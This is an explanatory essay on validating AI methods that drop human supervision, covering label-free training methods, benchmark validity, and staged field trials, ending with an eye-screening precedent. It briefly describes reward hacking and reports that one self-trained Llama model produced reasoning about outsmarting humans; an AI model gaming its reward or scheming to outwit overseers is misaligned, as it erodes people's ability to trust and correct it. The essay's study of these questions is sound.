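# Can AI methods that remove human supervision be validated in real-world use, and not only on benchmarks?

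## What supervision is removed, and what it means to validate the result

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks on a computer. People have traditionally supervised post-training by writing example answers or by comparing two answers and marking the better one. They also supervise the finished system when they read a draft before sending it or approve an action before the system takes it.

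Developers are trying to use less human supervision. Training without human judgements has produced good results, mostly in mathematics, programming and other tests with known answers. People disagree about whether those results are good evidence that the methods will work in a clinic, a law office or a customer-service desk. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "without human supervision", which covers two different things.

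### Two meanings of "without supervision"

Label-free training means training a model on signals from the model itself, another model or a program, with no human labels or ratings for the examples. A label is a judgment about one example, such as that an answer is correct or that one reply is better than another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe a clear case from Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had a pretrained Claude model label 5,000 pairs of answers, used the labels to train a second model that scores answers, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores, with no person rating any of the training answers.

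Operation without direct supervision means running a system so that no person approves or watches its actions as they happen. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose this and that it does not simply follow from how capable a system is. (An agent is an AI system that acts, for instance by browsing the web or running code.) They set out five roles for the user, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their running example changes only the user's role and keeps the model, tools and request fixed. As operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while as consultant, the user gives feedback on research that the agent plans and carries out. Even a very capable agent can therefore have to ask before every step. The "user" in their scheme may itself be an AI agent,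 so an agent can seek approval without any person supervising it.

Removing human supervision from a model's training is different from removing it from the model's use. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to draft replies to refund requests. The model learned entirely from labels it produced itself, but a clerk reads each draft before it goes out. A rival shop's model learned from thousands of replies that its clerks had rated, but it sends replies and pays refunds overnight without anyone checking them.

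Evidence about one of these arrangements is not evidence about the other. If the drafting model writes replies as good as those of a model trained on human ratings, the shop can stop paying raters, but it still doesn't know what would happen if the clerk stopped reading the drafts. Similarly, a year without problems at the rival shop would not support label-free training, since human ratings shaped the overnight model's behaviour.

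The Anthropic result concerns only training. Wen and colleagues compared an assistant trained without human labels with one trained on production-grade human labels. The two were level on average, with the label-free assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. Another scoring model graded their responses to a fixed set of prompts, so "safety" here means a score on safety-related prompts. Neither assistant was deployed. Wen and colleagues also say that humans would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

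### How training from ratings works, and why developers want to stop

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure scores it with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the procedure rewards.

In chess, the reward is easy to compute because the game has a winner. Nobody can write a formula that scores the tact of a reply to an angry customer, so developers turned to human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the technique, describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they run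 reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring each new output.

A reward model, then, is a model trained to score outputs in place of a human rater. In its standard form it gives each answer a score *r*, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater would prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The formula doesn't account for whether either answer is true. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is often only the better of those offered, and all of them may be wrong. Raters also have biases, such as favouring long answers or answers that agree with them, and a model can learn to satisfy those biases instead of giving better answers. This is called reward hacking, which means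 raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Label-free training takes the reward signal from a different source, but the signal is still a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can still exploit it.

One reason to give up human ratings is their cost. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of such data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that a smaller contract is about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. The expense recurs because ratings work best when raters judge the output of the model in training or a close relative. He notes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data.

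The other reason is that people may be unable to judge the work. Wen and colleagues tested this on the task of telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Their five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the label-free method reached 80%, as good as training on the true answers. Training on the annotators' labels would have taught the model to perform below its ability.

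The researchers could show that the method beat people only because the bloggers had stated their gender, which provided correct answers for scoring both. Nobody can run the same comparison on tasks that are too hard for people to judge and have no known answers, yet these are the tasks where label-free training is most attractive.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already removes part of the human supervision for checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose result a fixed rule can mark right or wrong. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored solution, or runs the model's code, and sets the reward according to the result. No one has to rate the outputs, but someone still has to supply the solutions. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that supplying them becomes too costly as models need harder problems, and eventually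 infeasible as models surpass human experts. Researchers are therefore interested in removing the stored solutions too, for example by having a model answer the same question many times and rewarding the most common answer.

### Why mathematics and code dominate

A voting scheme of that kind works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. This is trivial for numbers but not for letters of apology, and He and colleagues concede that many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes. Open-ended tasks such as advice, negotiation or research have many acceptable results and no answer key, which makes it as hard to mark the model afterwards as to train it this way. Studies therefore concentrate on tasks that are easy to mark. Wen and colleagues note that several parallel efforts were limited to mathematics or coding, and to particular models from the Qwen family.

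The marking is usually done with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The benchmark directly measures only how often a model's final answers to these problems are correct, so anyone who treats the score as a measure of reasoning has to defend that inference.

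Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that they measured what they claimed to. The sample doesn't include newer benchmarks for agents. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so I would treat the percentages as approximate, but the general pattern is clear.

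### Two ways for a good score to mislead

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability or property it is meant to measure. External validity is whether a result holds for people, places, tasks and times other than those tested. A test can lack either kind of validity even when its score is accurate.

The refund shop might build a benchmark from a thousand old requests and count the model right whenever its decision matches the clerk's. If the clerks approved almost everything to clear the queue, a model that approves everything will score very well. This is a failure of construct validity, because the benchmark measures agreement with the clerks instead of fair judgement. If the clerks' decisions were sound but all thousand requests came from domestic customers in a quiet month, the score may measure judgement accurately on those cases and still be a poor predictor of how the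 model will handle foreign customers in the week after Christmas. This is a failure of external validity, and adding more requests from the same month would not fix it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that adapts the rules of clinical and social-science trials to AI, adds internal validity, which means that the AI, and not something else that changed at the same time, caused the difference between two groups. Benchmarks compare outputs with a fixed test set, whereas these trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure what happens to them. For external validity, the paper advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about only one configuration of model, task, users and organisation, and to state what further evidence they would need to generalise beyond it.

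The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence it needs. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only slightly beyond the test. Claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further, because expert reasoning also draws on common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, which the problems barely test. They do not dismiss narrow tests, since a score too weak to support the broader claim may be enough for the narrower one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by some of the same researchers, reduces the procedure to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

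Salaudeen and colleagues observe that when a new training procedure improves scores across several benchmarks, it tends to help on new and real-world tasks as well. Label-free training is a training procedure, so its benchmark gains are some evidence that it will help in real-world use. But this evidence shows only that one method is better than another. It doesn't establish that the better model is good enough for the job, or that people should stop monitoring it.

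### From a test score to an empty chair

When people speak of validating a method that removes supervision, they may have any of three claims in mind.

**The method works on this test.** The shop's label-free model scores as well on the thousand stored requests as a model trained on ratings. A benchmark can settle this if the comparison accounts for chance variation, but many comparisons don't. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST, the US standards agency, treats benchmarks as one instrument among several. It says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

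**It works in this setting.** This claim is about the model drafting replies to live customers under the shop's own rules, with the shop's clerks checking them. The developer's scores alone cannot establish it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) expects the provider to supply evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations, and the deployer to justify using it locally, because general evidence does not show that the local workflow matches the test conditions.

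**It is safe there without direct supervision.** Suppose the model gets 2% of 10,000 monthly requests wrong, and the clerk catches nine in ten of those errors. Customers see 20 mistakes a month with the clerk and 200 without, though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. The earlier success depended on both the model and the clerk. The average error rate also hides differences between mistakes, and a duplicate refund is easier to undo than a deleted customer account. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* therefore rejects any universal accuracy threshold, and says an assessor should weigh how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether anyone can reverse them and what the alternatives would be. It also warns that averaging risks into a single score can hide a serious weakness.

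For the gravest risks, there is no trusted measure to compare an evaluation against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to evaluations of whether AI agents might escape human control, but it has to omit one standard check, agreement with such a measure.

There are three views on how far evidence can validate these methods. The most optimistic is that success on checkable tasks will carry over to open-ended ones, so good benchmark results already provide most of the evidence needed. A more cautious view is that benchmarks provide less than that, but staged field trials can validate the methods one setting at a time. These are planned tests on real users or real work, with the outcomes and the comparison fixed in advance. The sceptical view is that no trial can justify removing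 supervision, because the most important failures may be too rare to appear in a trial, or may appear only once supervision stops. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether the gains of label-free training extend beyond mathematics and code; whether benchmark scores predict results with real users and real work; how to judge results when there is no answer key; and whether good behaviour under test predicts good behaviour without supervision.

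## The view that success on checkable tasks will carry over

The optimistic view is that human labels are expensive and contain errors, and that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as truth, correctness and helpfulness from its training text, so further training only has to bring them out. On this view, a method that can do that on tasks where researchers can check the answers should also work on tasks where nobody knows them.

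### Who makes the argument

Wen and colleagues come closest to stating the view in full. They argue that developers "should not need to teach LMs much" about correctness, truthfulness or helpfulness, because pretrained models already represent these concepts. They cite earlier findings that a pretrained model, given enough attempts at each problem, can solve as many problems as the same model after post-training.

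Wen and colleagues also have some evidence of their own that human labels limit models. They asked GPT-4o, a heavily post-trained OpenAI model, to label pairs of chatbot answers, then trained a Llama model (from Meta's open family) on those labels. That Llama model reached 65.2% accuracy, against 65.5% for one trained on labels from people. The researchers tentatively suggest that GPT-4o judges helpfulness no better than the human data it learned from.

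David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have a similar hope for different reasons. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that human raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and that a model trained on their ratings cannot discover a strategy the raters fail to appreciate. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Physics World reports that Silver made the same case at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, arguing that giving an AI what humans already know leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

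Everyday tasks have no proof checker, so Silver and Sutton propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also supply these signals by reporting a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than predicting one, as an expert does when approving a recipe. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and would learn from the user's satisfaction to correct its choices over time.

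Wen and colleagues take the training signal from inside the model, while Silver and Sutton want it to come from outside. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without such grounding becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, which is a fair worry about a model that learns from its own labels. Their position also gives little support to the view that benchmark scores are nearly enough, since they hold that the system has to learn from what happens when it acts in the world.

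### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest label-free method rests on an old observation: if a model answers a question many times, its most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this into a reward. For each question the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answer from each one and finds the most common answer, *y*. Each response then earns

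R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

where ŷᵢ is the answer in response *i*. The training algorithm uses 32 of the responses to make high-reward answers more likely, and the process repeats. Because the model votes afresh each time, the labels can improve along with it.

The gains in mathematics were large. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for American school students, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

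| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so their scores are a poor guide to how they would do on new questions. But Zuo and colleagues also trained a model on one benchmark at a time and found that it improved on the others. In one experiment, the trained model's average attempt scored more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote, so training did more than teach the model to agree with its earlier votes.

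The results in the GPQA column give this view less support. These questions have fixed answers and are as easy to mark as the mathematics questions, but the gains are much smaller and one model got worse.

Part of the explanation may be that voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when it picks the wrong answer, provided the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and in ten attempts a model answers 7 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 7, so the three 7s are wrongly rewarded and the 12 wrongly gets nothing. But the six other answers correctly get nothing, so six of the ten rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote found the correct answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's mistakes were spread over many different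 numbers. Mistakes can scatter far less on a multiple-choice question because it has only a few possible answers.

The 92% also overstates how well the method works. When the vote is wrong, the only correct rewards are the zeros given to other wrong answers, and the only answer that training reinforces is a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can earn the reward and gain a larger share of the vote each round. This is more likely on harder problems because most of a model's attempts may share the same systematic error, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In one small model, Zuo and colleagues saw gains shrink from 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels to 17 on the hardest, which they attributed to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

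Proposed repairs include rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong (*What If Consensus Lies?*, 2026) and checking answers with an outside tool (*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*). Repairs that work only from inside the model are limited, though. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the error due to taking only a few samples from the error that would remain however many samples the model produced. They say this remaining bias is generally impossible to identify without external supervision.

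This is a serious problem for inferring success on uncheckable tasks from success on checkable ones. Zuo and colleagues could report 37% and 92% because AIME has an answer key. On a task without one, a developer could see the model's answers converge but could not tell from this whether they were converging on the truth or on a shared mistake.

### Rewarding confidence, or the reference answer

Voting only works when a program can count the answers, but a reward for confidence can be used on any text, including a letter, because a model assigns probabilities to the words in everything it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which uses such a reward. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program gives each one a "self-certainty" score, which is higher when the model is more confident. Training then makes the model more likely to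 produce the responses that scored well compared with the others in their group. The method relies on the observation that models tend to be less confident when a task is unfamiliar or they lack knowledge.

Nothing in the procedure is specific to mathematics, which makes it attractive to those who hold the optimistic view. But confidence is useful only as far as it tracks correctness, and a model can assign high confidence to a false answer. Training on confidence may also weaken this link, because a model can raise its score by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. Such rewards can collapse over long training runs, as the later discussion of gains outside mathematics and code describes.

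A less radical approach keeps the reference answers and drops the program or model that marks against them. Marking programs struggle when a correct answer can take many forms: if the reference is "metal fatigue", a program that looks for an exact match rejects "the steel had weakened from repeated loading". In verifier-free training the model writes its reasoning *z* about a question *x*, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer *y\**:

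R(z) = P(y* | x, z)

If a line of reasoning raises the model's probability for the reference answer, "metal fatigue", from 5% to 60%, its reward is 0.6, and no one needs a rule for deciding which answers are equivalent. This extends reinforcement learning to subjects such as law or medicine where questions have short reference answers. People still have to supply those answers as labels, and the method is less suitable for long answers, since a good letter of apology, for example, may share hardly a sentence with the reference letter.

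### A model that sets its own problems

Voting and confidence rewards still need a supply of questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that need in *Absolute Zero*. Their system has a single model invent programming puzzles and solve them, and uses the programming language Python to check the solutions.

Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one turns an input of 4 into 9. In one kind of puzzle, the model gets the program and the 4 and has to predict the 9. In another, it gets the program and the 9 and has to find an input that produces 9. In a third, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it wasn't given.

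A round of training goes as follows. Acting as proposer, the model looks at a few of its past puzzles and writes a different one. Python runs the program to find the true output. The system throws the puzzle out if the program crashes, uses certain risky system packages or gives different results on two runs. Acting as solver, the model then attempts the puzzle and earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

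r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is therefore zero for a puzzle that the solver always or never gets right. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.25 for a puzzle solved six times and 0.875 for one solved once. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the solver can only just solve. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

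The results are the best evidence here that skill can carry over from one kind of task to another. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it was trained only on code. Comparable models trained on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Overall, the self-taught model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model, which had used 57,000 curated examples.

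The strongest of the models trained on mathematics problems still led in mathematics, scoring 45.8. The gains depended on the starting model. A larger Qwen coding model gained 13.2 points, but a Llama model similar in size to the first model gained only 3.2.

A bigger difficulty is that the transfer from programming to mathematics, though a real step, is between two subjects with exact, checkable answers. The method also depends on a checker that is never wrong about what it checks, since whatever Python returns is by definition the program's output. Even within programming, Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random results to keep the checker simple. They suggest that the web, simulators or the real world could replace Python, which is close to what Silver and Sutton propose, but they tested none of these. They also say that the approach still needs oversight, after the Llama version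 produced some worrying reasoning about outsmarting humans.

### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no outside checker and covers tasks less exact than mathematics. The model receives a set of claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and labels each one true or false. ICM searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense as a whole, according to the pretrained model.

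It scores a set of labels *D* in two ways. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here *xᵢ* is a claim and *yᵢ* its label. A label to which the model gives a 90% probability adds −0.11 to the total and one at 50% adds −0.69, so a score closer to zero is better. On its own, this measure has an easy cheat. If every claim has the label "true", each label is simple to guess from the rest. ICM therefore also counts *I(D)*, the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, under a simple rule that people supply, for example that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right. The full score is

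U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

An example in the ICM paper helps show where the labels come from. It has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The consistency rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. In one, honesty and cheating on tests are the more harmless options, and in another, lying and correct code are, so neither fits a single idea of harm. The other two are the sensible labelling and its exact opposite, which are equally consistent. The model picks the sensible one because of how people use the word "harmless" in the text it learned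 from, so ICM relies heavily on human writing even though it uses no human labels.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give a few examples (usually eight) random labels and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to those already labelled.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
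4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(Δ/T), and otherwise undo it. Return to step 2.

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search, so ICM becomes steadily less likely to accept a worse score. A change that lowers U by 5 has about a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 2% by the thousandth. Because ICM can accept worse scores early on and revisit old labels, the search can recover from a bad start. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

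They then trained Llama models on the finished labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares the results with those from training on true or human labels and on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | ICM labels | True or human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K word problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) | 81.9% |
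| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) | 77.0% |

Every figure in the last row is well above the human judges' 60%. Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true. They reran the method on files with the true labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They also found that models did worse with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. The benchmarks may have appeared in Llama's pretraining text, which the team couldn't inspect, although the untrained models scored little better than chance on most of these tasks.

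The Alpaca result matters most for the optimistic view, because helpfulness has no answer key. The test counted the majority verdict of four human raters as correct, while the human training labels came from one rater per example. ICM's labels therefore matched the majority verdict better than a single person's labels did. This is useful and would save money, but it doesn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do, since people's judgement was the standard.

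### The assistant built on Claude 4 Sonnet

The most ambitious test of ICM was the chat assistant described earlier. It matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues labelled the 5,000 pairs of responses with a version of ICM adapted to long texts. Both assistants started from Claude 4 Sonnet and trained for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, code and instruction-following. On chat, the assistant trained without human labels learned up to 2.5 times as fast as the other.

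Label-free training did best here on chat and safety, where answers are not exact. This seems to support the optimistic view, since people often suspect that such training works only where answers are exact. But the grading was also weakest on chat and safety. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, not users, scored the replies to prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark built to test reward models. The labels and the grades both came from Claude models, so if these models share a bias, such as one toward a certain style, it would raise the label-free assistant's score without anyone noticing.

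Another result from the same project suggests some caution about that score. Wen and colleagues also tested how often the reward models picked the better of two responses on RewardBench. The Sonnet-based model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. Its advantage was clearest on two difficult parts of the test. On one of these, a set of chat questions, it reached 66% while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. The human labels therefore produced a more accurate reward model, but the Opus reward model did not rate the resulting assistant as better. Either the extra accuracy makes little difference in training, or it made a difference that the Opus scores did not reflect.

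The comparison between models also fits the view poorly. If pretrained models already hold the relevant concepts, human labels should matter less as models improve. But with 5,000 examples, ICM slightly beat human labels on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and lost to them on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and ICM's own accuracy did rise with the stronger model. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free training to win once models are broadly better than people at the task, but this has yet to be confirmed.

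The case for ICM is stronger where good labels are scarce. A Sonnet-based reward model trained on 5,000 of ICM's labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, and with Haiku the margin was 15.2%. A hospital department or a small law firm is much more likely to have 500 expert judgements than 5,000.

A method that clearly beats human labels might still not produce a good product. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants on Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000 episodes each, one without human labels and one with human supervision. The label-free assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, but the version of Haiku that Anthropic had released won 92% against the same human-supervised assistant. The researchers attribute the gap to the released model's much longer training on more data. That explanation is reasonable, but it means neither assistant was close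 to something a company would sell.

### Preferences the model cannot guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the better one mentioned it. They told the model only to say which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can bring out only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and ordinary ideas about good poetry don't include a preference for the sun.

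The example is artificial, and a defender of the view can fairly reply that the reader could make the concept prominent by telling the model to prefer poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues expect developers to use ICM in roughly this way, with people writing the principles and the model labelling which response follows them better.

The reply works for preferences that someone can write down. The online shop could state its 30-day refund limit in a sentence, but it would have more trouble stating how its best clerk decides that a late request deserves an exception, because she may never have put it into words. A model that labels its own examples will fill such gaps with whatever its pretraining suggests a reasonable shop would do. Its labels will be consistent with each other but may be wrong for this shop. Tests on mathematics wouldn't reveal this problem, because the right answer to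 an equation doesn't depend on who is asking. This risk is also why Wen and colleagues want people to check that a model interprets its principles as intended.

Grounded rewards could supply some of what the clerk never wrote down. The shop might train its model on complaints, repeat orders and the cost of refunds to learn which exceptions were worth making. But it could collect those signals only by letting the model deal with real customers. Silver and Sutton accept that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and so require "a high bar of trust". They also point out that an AI can learn from real-world results only as fast as those results arrive. An AI may help to design a drug, but the drug still has to go through its trials.

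## The view that staged field trials can validate these methods

Regulators require drug trials because a good laboratory result may not hold up in patients. People who favour staged field trials apply the same reasoning to AI, and point out that other fields have already taken people out of decisions this way. American clinics can screen diabetic patients for eye disease without a doctor reading the images, and in several American cities cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In both cases a company gathered evidence before removing the human from a limited task in limited places.

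This position doesn't depend on any theory of what a pretrained model already knows. If an agent decides refunds well, it matters little to the shop whether the agent's training labels came from people or from the model. But somebody has to repeat the trials for each new system and setting.

### A trial for the refund agent

Suppose the online shop wants an agent trained without human labels to decide its 10,000 monthly refund requests. The task is open-ended, since two sensible clerks may disagree about whether to refund a coat returned four days after the 30-day limit. A staged trial could have eight steps.

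1. State the claim and the setting. "The agent handles refunds well" is too vague to test. The shop might claim instead that, on domestic orders under $100, the agent's error rate is at most one percentage point above that of a model trained on clerks' ratings. It also has to say who decides what counts as an error. Two senior clerks could read each case without knowing which model decided it, with a third to break ties. (The panel will make errors of its own, which is a problem for a later section.)

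2. Freeze the version. The model, its instructions, its tools and the text of the refund policy stay the same until the trial ends. If the shop rents the model from a developer, the contract has to rule out unannounced updates.

3. Run it silently. For a month the clerks decide every request as usual, while the agent records what it would have done and the clerks never see its answers. Mistakes cost nothing at this stage. But a silent run can't test a conversation: if the agent would have asked for a photograph of the torn seam, no customer is there to send one.

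4. Compare it at random with a label-trained model. Both models start from the same pretrained model and have the same tools, and only one has learned from the clerks' ratings. A program assigns each customer to one or the other by chance. (It assigns customers and not requests, because someone who gets a refusal may write again.) Clerks still approve every decision, and the panel marks what the model proposed before any correction. This is the only step that tests label-free training itself. With *n* cases per model and an error rate *p* of about 2%, the 95% margin on the difference between them is roughly 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n). With 5,000 cases each, that is 0.55 points, which is narrow enough to test the claim. With 1,000 each it is 1.2 points, which is not. The panel therefore has to mark about 10,000 cases, and at three minutes a case for two readers that comes to 1,000 hours. The shop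 avoided paying for human judgement in training and has to buy a good deal of it here.

5. Withdraw approval first where errors are small and reversible. The agent might begin by paying refunds of up to $20 inside the 30-day limit without a clerk. Refusals stay with the clerks for longer, since a customer who gets a wrong refusal may simply leave. Late requests come after that, and closing an account for suspected fraud comes last, if at all. Small errors can add up, because the same weakness is present in every conversation the agent has. If one customer finds a phrase that always produces a refund and posts it online, 500 strangers could take $10,000 overnight. A daily cap on payments would limit the damage.

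6. Audit a random sample. Complaints are a poor check, since nobody complains about a refund they didn't deserve. Suppose 4,000 payments a month now go out without approval, and the panel marks 400 of them, drawn by a lottery that the agent can't influence. If eight are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9%.

7. Fix the stopping rules in advance. A single payment to an account that never bought anything might end the trial at once. For ordinary errors, the clerks might take approval back if more than 16 of the 400 are wrong. At a true error rate of 2%, this rule gives a false alarm in about one month in 300. If the rate jumps to 6%, the rule has about a 95% chance of catching it in the first month. If the rate creeps up to 3%, the chance is only about one in ten. The shop should know this before it starts, and it should keep enough trained clerks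 to take the work back.

8. Repeat at other sites. A furniture shop would need its own run, and so would this shop's foreign orders.

Passing such a trial would justify letting an agent make certain decisions for certain customers, at a known error rate. The trial would provide much less evidence about very rare disasters, because ruling them out requires so many failure-free cases.

### Eye screening without a doctor

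Medicine has a precedent for the early steps. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and early treatment works well. The IDx-DR system looks for it in photographs of the eye. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The system then reported that a patient had more than mild disease, that the patient did not, or that the images were too poor to judge.

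Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three specialist readers, who never saw the system's output, graded them by majority vote. The researchers used these grades as the reference standard, meaning the answers they treated as correct. The maker, IDx, paid for the study, but an outside firm locked the software before the study began, held the results, and gave the company no access to either until the data were final.

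The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease whose results the researchers could analyse, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, this gave a sensitivity (the share of diseased people it caught) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of the others it cleared) of 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. However, the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and the 95% interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. Human examiners may do no better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

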